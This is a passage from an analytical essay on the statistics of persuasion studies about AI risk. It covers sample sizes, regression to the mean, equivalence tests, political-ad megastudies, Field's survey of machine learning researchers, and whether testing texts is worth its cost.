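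$$2.8 \times 2 \times \sqrt{2/700} \approx 0.30$$

The smallest difference between essays that Alexander could reliably detect was about 0.3 points, while the whole rise in concern was 0.5 points. If one essay had raised concern by 0.6 points and another by 0.4, he would have missed the difference slightly more than half the time.

| Real gap between two essays | Chance of a significant result with 700 readers each | Readers per essay for 80% power |
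|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 15% | 6,300 |
| 0.2 points | 46% | 1,600 |
| 0.3 points | 80% | 700 |
| 0.5 points | over 99% | 250 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many readers. To detect a gap of 0.1 points among four essays, Alexander would have needed about 25,000 readers, not counting the control group.

The standard deviation of 2 is a guess, and probably a low one. A Slate Star Codex commenter called switchnode found in the raw data that 15 to 20% of respondents had chosen 1 or 10 on the questions switchnode checked. If those people split evenly between the two ends and everyone else chose 5 or 6, the standard deviation would already be about 2. The other respondents' answers surely varied more than that. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the smallest gap the experiments could reliably detect rises to 0.37 points.

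The experiment was better at detecting an exposure effect than a content effect, because Alexander could compare the control group with all four AI risk groups together. A half-point difference in that comparison would be nearly six standard errors. So it is not surprising that he found an exposure effect and no content effects, even if both exist.

PedroS's count of persuaded readers lets us check this without guessing a standard deviation. In that count, the AI risk essays beat the control by an average of 13 percentage points. With 700 readers per essay, the margin of error for the gap between any two essays is about 5 points in either direction, or about 7 if PedroS could only count people who had taken the pre-test. One essay could therefore have had a real advantage worth more than a third of the exposure effect and gone undetected. The count gives no hint of a difference, though, because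 four equally persuasive essays would typically end up about 4 points apart by chance, and these were only 2.4 apart.

### How far apart equally good texts can look

The Observatory's studies have the opposite problem, because chance alone can separate items that are equally good. They gave each item to only 50 people, so with the same assumed standard deviation, each item's average rise has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.28 points. The gap between the highest and lowest average rises also tends to grow with the number of items, because each extra item is another chance of an extreme result. If all the items were equally good, that gap would average 1.1 standard errors with two items, 2.7 with seven and 3.1 with ten.

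If seven items were equally good, the gap in concern between the highest and lowest would therefore typically be about 0.76 points. In the Existential Risk Observatory's study of April 2023, the gap was 0.8 points. The Observatory suggested trust, fame and length as explanations for the differences between items, but those differences may have been due to chance.

This also depends on the standard deviation, which is assumed here because the Observatory did not report it. If people's changes in concern varied less than assumed, with a standard deviation below about 1.4, chance would produce a span of 0.8 less than one time in twenty. Some of the difference between the items would then probably be real.

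The results of the first study, from December 2022, are harder to attribute to chance. That study measured the share of people whose awareness rose, and the standard error of a share depends only on the share and the number of people. If all ten items had really raised awareness among 40% of participants, the gap between the highest and lowest results would typically have been about 21 percentage points. The gap was 38 points, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some of these items probably did work better than others, unless the groups differed, for instance in nationality.

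On the same measure in April 2023, the items spanned about 22 points, but seven equally effective items would span about 19 by chance. So only one of the two studies gives good evidence that the items differed.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

A text that scores highest in a small test usually does so partly because it is good and partly by chance. When a researcher tests it again on new readers, it is still good, but chance is no more likely to favor it than any other text, so its score tends to fall. This is regression to the mean again, among texts instead of readers.

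We can estimate how far the scores should fall. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has the convenient property that independent sources of variation add up:

$$\text{variance of the measured scores} = \text{variance of the real effects} + \text{variance from noise}$$

The Observatory's seven rises in concern have a variance of about 0.091. Noise alone should contribute 0.28², or 0.080, which leaves 0.011, about an eighth of the total, for real differences. The best guess for each item is therefore about an eighth as far from the average of 1.2 as its measured rise. This lowers the figure for the Economist from 1.5 to about 1.25 and raises the figure for the Fox News video from 0.7 to about 1.15, so a roughly twofold difference becomes a gap of 0.1 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 2, each best guess is about half as far from the average as the measured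 rise, and the gap is 0.4 points.

People can overrate results in the same way when they pay attention only to significant ones. Ward and colleagues found that stories about one victim raised concern by 0.06 points more than statistics did. In a study of that size, a measured difference had to be at least roughly 0.05 points to be significant. If the real difference was 0.03, any significant result would have overstated it by more than half.

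The usual remedy is to retest the winning argument on new people and rely on the second result. Nobody seems to have done this for the Observatory's items or for the AI Impacts arguments.

### Showing that two texts are equally good

A nonsignificant result is not enough to show that all serious texts work equally well, because a study with very few readers can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on the claim that the texts are equally good.

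The researcher first decides the smallest gap that would matter, say 0.2 points. To test whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the real gap, and checks whether all of it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. (The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% chance of error.) A small study gives a wide interval and so fails the test, however similar its averages are.

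If two of Alexander's essays had exactly the same average score, and the standard deviation was 2, the interval for the difference between them would have run from −0.18 to 0.18. He could have concluded that the essays were within 0.2 points of each other, but not within 0.1. To have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal essays are within 0.1 points, he would have needed about 6,900 readers for each. Alexander reported no equivalence test, so his experiment established only that there was no significant difference.

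### One essay per argument

More readers would not answer Otto's objection to Johanna's dissertation, that a single text of each kind cannot show why one did better. The content effect of an essay is really a sum, $C = A + W$, where $A$ is the effect of its argument and $W$ is the effect of how the writer presented it. Comparing the two essays gives

$$(A_1 + W_1) - (A_2 + W_2)$$

With several essays per argument, preferably by different writers, the differences in writing average out.

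Detecting a better argument may take many essays. Suppose that one argument is 0.2 points better than another, and that essays making the same argument vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Even with unlimited readers, a researcher would need about 16 essays per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 32 essays per argument, about 100 readers per essay would be enough. Spreading 3,200 readers over 32 essays is therefore far more informative about the argument than giving them all the same essay. Writing 64 essays used to be a serious obstacle, but language models can now easily produce many versions of an argument.

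*From Catastrophic to Concrete* measured individual messages precisely, but not themes. Each message appeared so often that chance should have shifted its score by only about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But only three messages were about extinction, which is too few for a precise estimate of how messages on that theme score in general.

### Rules about what persuades people

Researchers have studied persuasion on other subjects far more thoroughly, and their work gives some idea of how much a message's content usually affects its persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Each study compared two versions of a message, and together the studies covered 30 choices a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's case.

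O'Keefe and Hoeken express the advantage of one version as a correlation, $r$, which is 0 if the two work equally well. Across the 30 choices, the median $r$ was about 0.10, or a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. They compare this to the difference between IQ scores of 133 and 136.

They also calculated a prediction interval for each choice, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. A confidence interval instead covers where the average across studies probably lies. That average can be clearly positive even when many individual studies find a negative effect. The table lists the choices most relevant to texts about AI risk.

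| Choice | Studies | Average advantage ($r$) | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence over less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Strong arguments over weak ones | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Vivid over dull | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Humorous over serious | 58 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Strong threat over mild threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Narrative over non-narrative | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
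| Identifiable victim over none | 41 | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Two-sided over one-sided | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the range includes both positive and negative values. For example, frightening messages work slightly better on average, but the milder message could easily do better in the next study. This is a good reason not to conclude much from Johanna's single fear article or from one set of stories about victims. Specifying the circumstances, such as the kind of audience, didn't make the results much larger or more consistent.

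Strong arguments beat weak ones on average, which fits the view that content matters. But the weak arguments in these experiments are often deliberately feeble, so the result doesn't help much in choosing between two serious essays.

An $r$ of 0.10 is small for persuasion research but not for the AI studies. On a scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be a difference of 0.4 points. That is most of the rise Alexander measured, and he would probably have detected it. The true average effects may be smaller, though, because O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that studies with small effects may have gone unpublished. They also calculate that a study needs 780 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably, whereas the median study had 161.

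### How much individual messages differ

Political campaigns have tested their advertisements on a scale that nobody has matched for AI risk. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. Democratic or left-leaning campaigns ran the experiments in 2018 and 2020 through a company called Swayable. Each respondent watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving, then answered questions about the candidates. Hewitt and colleagues had access to every experiment that fit their criteria, so campaigns could not leave out the advertisements that failed.

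They used a more elaborate version of the variance subtraction above to separate real differences between the ads from noise. The table gives the results for vote choice in percentage points, with the first spread corrected from 1.5 to 1.4 according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of the real effects |
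|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidential race | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation of the real effects is about half the average effect. An ad that is one standard deviation better than average is therefore about one and a half times as persuasive. In absolute terms the differences are tiny, at most 0.03 standard deviations of vote choice. (For the middle row, the evidence that the ads differed at all was just short of significance.)

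Hewitt and colleagues then tried to predict which ads would do well. Research assistants recorded features such as an ad's tone, its speaker and the emotions it appealed to. Features associated with success in one set of elections mostly failed to predict it in the next. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a consistent, significant result: pushier ads in 2020 made people like the candidate more, though they did not clearly win more votes. Within a single set of elections, the main features together explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the errata (the article gives 32%). But a campaign can't use this in advance if different features matter each time.

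Since rules did not work, Hewitt and colleagues simulated what campaigns would gain by testing their ads. They assumed that a Senate campaign pays $200 per extra vote for advertising, $15,000 to make an ad, and $2.50 for each test participant. A campaign with $5 million could then expect about 25,000 extra votes without testing. It would gain roughly 15,000 more if it spent the best share of its budget, about 10 to 13%, on making and testing several ads. A campaign with $1 million could expect about 5,000 extra votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it.

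These gains depend on the assumption that an ad's advantage in a survey shrinks in the real world by the same proportion as its total effect. Apparently nobody has tested this assumption, and it matters a lot because, according to the errata, the total effect is about 100 times smaller in the field than in the survey. Four of the eight researchers also have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells the tests. But testing has some independent support. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed other researchers' data on policy ads, the ads that did better the first time also tended to do better six months later.

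O'Keefe and Hoeken's findings are compatible with those of Hewitt and colleagues, although the first may seem to show that content hardly matters and the second that it does. They measured different things. O'Keefe and Hoeken measured how much a general choice, such as using humor, helps on average. A particular joke may help or hurt depending on the subject, the audience and the rest of the text. These effects partly cancel in the average, but they still make some texts more persuasive than others. General advice about persuasive writing can therefore be nearly useless even when testing individual texts is worthwhile.

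### Whether texts about AI risk differ as much as ads

If the effects of essays on AI risk varied as much as those of political ads, relative to their average, Alexander's half-point rise would imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between essays. The best and worst of four such essays would typically differ by about half a point, a gap he would almost certainly have detected. So the effects of his essays probably varied less than those of political ads do. But even with that much variation, four essays would by chance fall within 0.3 points of one another about one time in six, so this isn't conclusive.

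The results for the Observatory's items support the same conclusion. If the items' effects varied as much as those of ads, relative to their average, the average rise of 1.2 points would imply a standard deviation of 0.6 points between items. Seven items that varied this much would produce results as similar as the Observatory's only about one time in forty. But part of the 1.2 points may come from measurement, which would make the expected differences smaller and the similarity less surprising.

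Texts about AI risk may differ less in their effects than political ads do because the texts tend to repeat one another. Ads for the same candidate can discuss health care, the opponent's record or the candidate's childhood, while Alexander's four essays all explained why a superintelligence might kill everyone. A wider range of arguments might produce larger differences in effect.

Recent climate research shows what a larger test might look like. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get people to take public, political and financial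 action on climate change. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that the study tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents, including one in which people wrote about why protecting the environment is patriotic.

If Goldwert and colleagues divided their participants evenly among the 17 approaches and a control group, each group had about 1,700 people. That would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 points on Alexander's scale, but not 0.1. Recent tests of AI messages have been smaller. Engagious, for example, used focus groups, which can suggest messages worth testing but are too small to rank them.

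## Whether the finding holds for machine learning researchers

Most people in the studies so far were members of the public or readers of one blog. Machine learning researchers are a smaller audience, but they build the systems that texts on AI risk are about, and some could work on making those systems safer. They are also more likely to already have an opinion. None of the ten self-described experts in Kestin and Soares's audience raised their estimate after the talk.

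*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes what appears to be the only recent experiment on how different texts change researchers' views of AI risk. The texts all had about the same effect, as Alexander's essays did. But Alexander's essays all raised concern, whereas none of Field's texts clearly did.

Larger surveys, such as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the one in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, record what researchers believe but don't test whether reading a text changes those beliefs.

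### Field's experiment

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

Participants first rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the statements come close to measuring concern. One was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and the other was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Participants then spent up to five minutes reading a randomly assigned text and rated the nine statements again.

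Three of the texts were warnings. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarized the fear that advanced AI will pursue the wrong goals. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is influential but deals mostly with technologies other than AI. The excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth text, the control, was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. It mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defines as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

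After reading, participants agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned, but neither change was significant. Field also found no significant differences between the texts, and even Aschenbrenner's emotional scenario and the WIRED article got similar responses.

The participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. At least some of them had evidently followed the argument they read and rejected it. One complained that their text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that its author had extrapolated naively from a graph.

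### What 22 readers per text can show

Field found no good evidence that reading a text raised researchers' concern or that the text's content made a difference, so the result does not confirm that any serious text raises their concern. Perhaps no short text has much effect on them.

Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. To estimate what Field could have detected, we can suppose that half of them gave the same answer to a statement both times and the others moved by one point. The changes would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

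| Comparison | Smallest effect Field could reliably detect (points out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Readers of the three warnings, before and after | 0.24 |
| The three warnings together against the WIRED article | 0.48 |
| One warning against another | 0.59 |

On a five-point scale, the rise in Alexander's experiment would be about 0.2 points, and the average rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's second study about 0.5. Field's study could reliably detect a difference between two warnings only if the gap between them was larger than the Observatory's average rise. The similar results for the texts are therefore very weak evidence that researchers respond to them equally.

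Field found no clear rise, and would almost certainly have seen one if the warnings had affected researchers as much as the Observatory's items affected the public. A rise as small as Alexander's would have been easier to miss. Researchers therefore probably respond less than members of the public who are new to the subject, although the questions differed and the standard deviation is a guess.

Two features of the survey could have hidden an effect. Before reading anything, 77% of participants already agreed that researchers should be concerned, so agreement had little room to rise. On whether the risks are overstated, the average answer was 3.13, which left ample room in both directions. The control was also not entirely neutral, since people who read about blocking malicious uses learn that such uses exist. If the control article made them a little more concerned, the warnings would look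 less effective by comparison.

### Settled views or too little reading

Field attributes the result to researchers' settled worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. If these beliefs support one another, a text that challenges one must also overcome the rest. For example, someone who sees AI as a tool can dismiss the claim that an AI might resist being switched off because they believe it would have no goals.

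This is plausible, but the evidence for it is that people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others, and beliefs can go together without being hard to change. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, a modest threshold. A better test would be whether people with the most consistent answers changed their views least after reading.

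The rival explanation is that five minutes is too short and 87 people are too few. Interviews that Vael Gates conducted with 97 AI researchers in early 2022 give this some support. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments for AI risk and discussed the researcher's objections. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

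Like Wilson's pilot, the interviews had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of being influenced. Gates also asked the follow-up questions personally. A lasting effect was not necessarily an increase in concern. The interviews still roughly test Field's explanation. If settled worldviews were the main obstacle, researchers who rejected the arguments should have reported fewer lasting effects than those who accepted them. But Gates found that sympathy for the arguments did not predict who would report a lasting effect.

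Both explanations could be right. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suggests that people who are established in their careers have more formal models of the world and resist change more, so changing their minds takes much more of a dialogue. A reader who thinks Aschenbrenner extrapolates naively from a graph gets no reply when reading the excerpt, but an interviewer can respond to the objection. To separate the effect of conversation from that of time, a study would need to give some researchers an hour of reading and others an hour of discussion.

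It is also uncertain how far Field's results apply to other researchers, or to researchers now. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which most participants saw serious risks in AI that automates AI research, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Those who expressed minimal concern were largely academics, the group that made up most of Field's sample. However, Field's few industry respondents were slightly more likely than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated.

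### Why familiarity goes with concern

Field also found that participants who knew more about AI safety were more worried. One of the concepts in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The better participants knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to keep control of AI systems as they become more capable. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

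Many participants did not know these ideas, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching researchers the basic concepts should make them more concerned.

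The correlation does not show that reading about AI safety raises concern, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, but this does not show that studying machine learning makes people less worried about AI.

The safety researchers in the sample are a further problem. They know the terms because of their jobs, and many presumably chose those jobs because they were concerned. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 among the academics. Even a small group can produce a correlation across the whole sample if it differs from everyone else on both measures. If there is no relationship within either group, the correlation is

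$$r = -p(1-p)\,d_1 d_2$$

where $p$ is the small group's share of the sample, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the sizes of its two differences from everyone else, in standard deviations of the whole sample. Here $p$ is about 0.09. The difference in belief is about 1.7 points, or 1.4 standard deviations. If the safety researchers' familiarity with instrumental convergence was 2 standard deviations higher, the formula gives

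$$r = -0.09 \times 0.91 \times 2 \times 1.4 \approx -0.23$$

This equals the correlation Field found, but the exact match is a coincidence, because the 2 is a guess based on how few of the other participants knew the term. Still, a handful of safety researchers could account for most of the correlation, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether they do.

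The pattern also appears in a much larger survey that gave respondents nothing to read. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the views of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. On a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, both groups gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes. (The paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought more put such outcomes above 10%, which cannot be right if their median was 5%.) So even the correlation seems to depend on the question. Grace and colleagues also caution that some researchers may have thought more about the question because they were already concerned.

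Field's reading experiment randomly assigned who read a warning, so it is better evidence about cause and effect than either correlation. It found no clear effect, but longer study could still have one. Someone who has spent a month on the technical literature may see things that a five-minute excerpt leaves out.

### What researchers like to read

In 2022, before Field's survey, Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety researchers prefer. They randomly selected authors from three major machine learning conferences. About 28 people rated eight short pieces, some of them videos, on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

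Researchers preferred technical pieces written for people like them, usually by other machine learning researchers. A blog series by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI*, did best. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, popular among people already interested in AI risk, came last. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for more empirical evidence.

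The pieces differed in what they claimed as well as in style. Steinhardt's posts hardly discussed existential risk, while Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were among the most direct about it. Texts that claim less are easier to agree with, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each piece claimed. Participants also received the pieces in the same order, so they judged the later ones after learning much of the subject from the earlier ones. Gates's own talk came second, and participants probably knew Gates was running the survey.

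Researchers may also have been responding to the authors' standing in the field. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. It is harder to suspect a colleague, or someone who wrote a standard textbook, of misunderstanding the research. One reader of the pilot's results suggested giving researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped, to separate the effect of reputation from the effect of technical style.

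Gates and Burns did not measure whether any piece changed researchers' concern. Other results suggest that approval of a piece is a poor measure of its effect on concern. Field's participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it did not measurably change their views more than the other texts did. Grace and colleagues showed researchers a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

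Researchers have to read a text before it can affect them, and they are probably more likely to finish one they like. Suppose that 30% of the researchers who receive a technical post finish it and become 0.1 points more concerned, while 10% finish a philosophical essay and become 0.2 points more concerned. Averaged over everyone who received them, the post raises concern by 0.03 points and the essay by 0.02. An experiment that gets everyone to read to the end would instead find that the essay raises concern more.

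## How much effort the choice of argument deserves

Suppose someone has $6,000 and four serious texts about AI risk, but doesn't know which text is best. They could spend the money testing the texts on a sample of readers and use the winner, or pick one at random and spend the money on reaching more people. The better option depends mainly on how much the texts differ in effectiveness and how many people will read the one they choose.

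### What a test is worth

Let τ be the standard deviation of the texts' real effects and $s$ the standard error of each text's measured score. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$, and the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. As with the Existential Risk Observatory's news items, only part of the winner's lead is real. That part is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, the share of the variance that comes from real differences. Multiplying the lead by this share gives the expected gain over picking a text at random:

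$$\text{gain} = 1.03\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2} = 1.03\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

The table shows this gain as a percentage of a 0.5-point exposure effect, which is roughly what Alexander found. The calculations use an assumed standard deviation of 2 points for changes in concern, so $s$ is about 0.08 with 600 readers per text and 0.28 with 50.

| Spread of real effects (τ) | 50 readers per text | 600 readers per text | Unlimited readers |
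|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.1 points | 7% | 16% | 21% |
| 0.3 points | 45% | 60% | 62% |

A small test captures most of the possible gain if the texts differ a lot, and even a large test is nearly worthless if they barely differ.

The middle row is probably closest to the truth. The earlier estimate of how much the Observatory's items really differed implies a τ of about 0.1, or about 0.2 if people's changes in concern varied less than assumed.

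In that row, using twelve times as many readers only slightly more than doubles the gain. Testing more texts can be a better use of the same participants. The highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so splitting 2,400 people among eight texts instead of four raises the gain from 16% to 19%, provided all eight are worth using.

### Testing or finding more readers

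A text that raises concern by 16% more per reader is worth as much as 16% more readers. At $2.50 per participant, the price that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for political campaigns, testing four texts on 600 people each costs $6,000, and testing them on 50 each costs $500. With τ at 0.1, the two tests compare as follows:

| Audience | $6,000 test is worth | Cost per extra reader | $500 test is worth | Cost per extra reader |
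|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class of 30 | 5 readers | $1,250 | 2 readers | $240 |
| A mailing to 2,000 | 320 readers | $19 | 140 readers | $3.60 |
| A campaign reaching 2 million | 320,000 readers | 1.9 cents | 140,000 readers | 0.4 cents |

A test is worth running if finding another reader would cost more than the figure in the table. A teacher should therefore pick a text without testing. For a single mailing, even the small test makes sense only if new readers are expensive. The campaign should almost certainly run the small test, but the large one is less clearly worthwhile. Under Coppock and colleagues' most favorable assumptions, an op-ed costs 1.25 cents per reader, so $6,000 would buy 480,000 readers, which is more than the large test is worth. With an audience of 20 million, the large test would easily be worth its cost.

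If τ is only 0.02, even the small test costs about 9 cents per extra reader for the campaign of 2 million, so the money would be better spent on reaching more people. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar cutoff in their simulations. The best share of the budget to spend on testing was zero if the real effects of ads varied by only 1% of their average, and 13 to 17% if they varied by about 100%.

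Testing is cheaper when the audience itself can serve as the sample. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, study the common practice of sending two versions of an email to part of a mailing list and then the better one to everybody else. A longer test identifies the better version more reliably, but more people receive the worse one and fewer are left to benefit. For a list of $N$ people and two texts that seem equally promising beforehand, the best number of people to test each text on is

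$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{N}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2\right)^2} - \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of individual readers' changes, here 2 points. With τ at 0.1, the best test uses about 240 people per text for a list of 2,000, and about 9,700 for a list of a million. The average rise in concern across the whole list is then about 5% higher for the small list and 11% higher for the large one than if everyone had received the same randomly chosen text.

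A conventional test with 80% power to detect a gap of 0.1 points would need 6,300 people per text, several times the full list of 2,000. With 240 per text, the result will rarely be significant. Feit and Berman argue that the sender should use the text that scored higher anyway. If the two texts are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference, and if they are far apart, even a small test will usually identify the better one. A researcher trying to show that one argument is more persuasive needs much stronger evidence than someone who has to send one of two emails.

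A mailing list usually records who opened an email or clicked a link. Measuring concern requires a survey, which many recipients will ignore, so the sender may end up choosing the text that works best on people who answer surveys.

### How much first exposure is left to give

These calculations use an exposure effect measured in 2016. A text may add less now, because far fewer people are new to the subject.

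In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (described in Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought keeping AI under human control should be a government priority. In a Quinnipiac poll from the same month, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned (cited in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

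The timing of the change also suggests that much of the exposure effect has already happened. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. We would expect this pattern if hearing about AI's dangers has a large effect the first time and little afterward. The Observatory ran both of its studies around the time of the jump, so its participants had probably heard much less about AI than Americans have now. People today may respond more like Alexander's better-informed readers, whose concern rose by only about 0.3 points.

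A smaller exposure effect could make the choice of text either more or less important. Suppose the effect has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 points. If the differences between texts haven't changed, τ is still 0.1, and testing four texts on 600 people each gains 40% instead of 16%, because the same advantage is added to a smaller average. But if the differences have shrunk in proportion to the effect, τ is 0.04 and the gain is only 9%. To find out which is true, researchers would need to give different texts to people who already know the subject well.

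Many people have probably also not yet encountered the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, including some who already worry about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A poll may count someone like Theusch as concerned even if the idea of losing control of AI is new to him.

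Pew's question about daily life does not separate these worries. Its result stayed level after 2023, while the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction in the Observatory's surveys rose from about 12% to 34%. So new people were still encountering the argument, and two-thirds still did not think of AI unprompted. Quinnipiac's question mentions a threat to human survival, and some who said they were somewhat concerned may never have considered it before.

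Concern also has room to rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats consider AI risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Opinion is still changing on some questions. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly 4 in 10 adults believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Many people outside the United States are more favorable toward AI. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

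The older figures therefore probably overstate the effect of one more text on an American who follows the news, but they may still be about right for someone who has heard only about jobs or deepfakes. Even a highly educated audience can be less convinced than the public. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed when asked the same question in 2024.

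### Whether concern leads to action

Most people who try to raise concern about AI risk hope readers will do something, such as support a law or change careers. No published study seems to have raised people's concern about AI risk and then checked whether they acted on it.

The closest evidence comes from causes other than AI risk. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked with British adults for about seven minutes on average about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The two experiments involved 14,779 people. Compared with a control group that talked with an AI about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points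 in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The conversations that changed people's opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it increased signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

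If the same holds for AI risk, choosing a text by how much it raises concern could be pointless for someone who wants readers to act. Let ρ be the correlation between the texts' true effects on concern and on action. Choosing by concern then increases action by only ρ times as much as choosing by an equally accurate test of action, which is half as much when ρ is 0.5 and not at all when ρ is zero.

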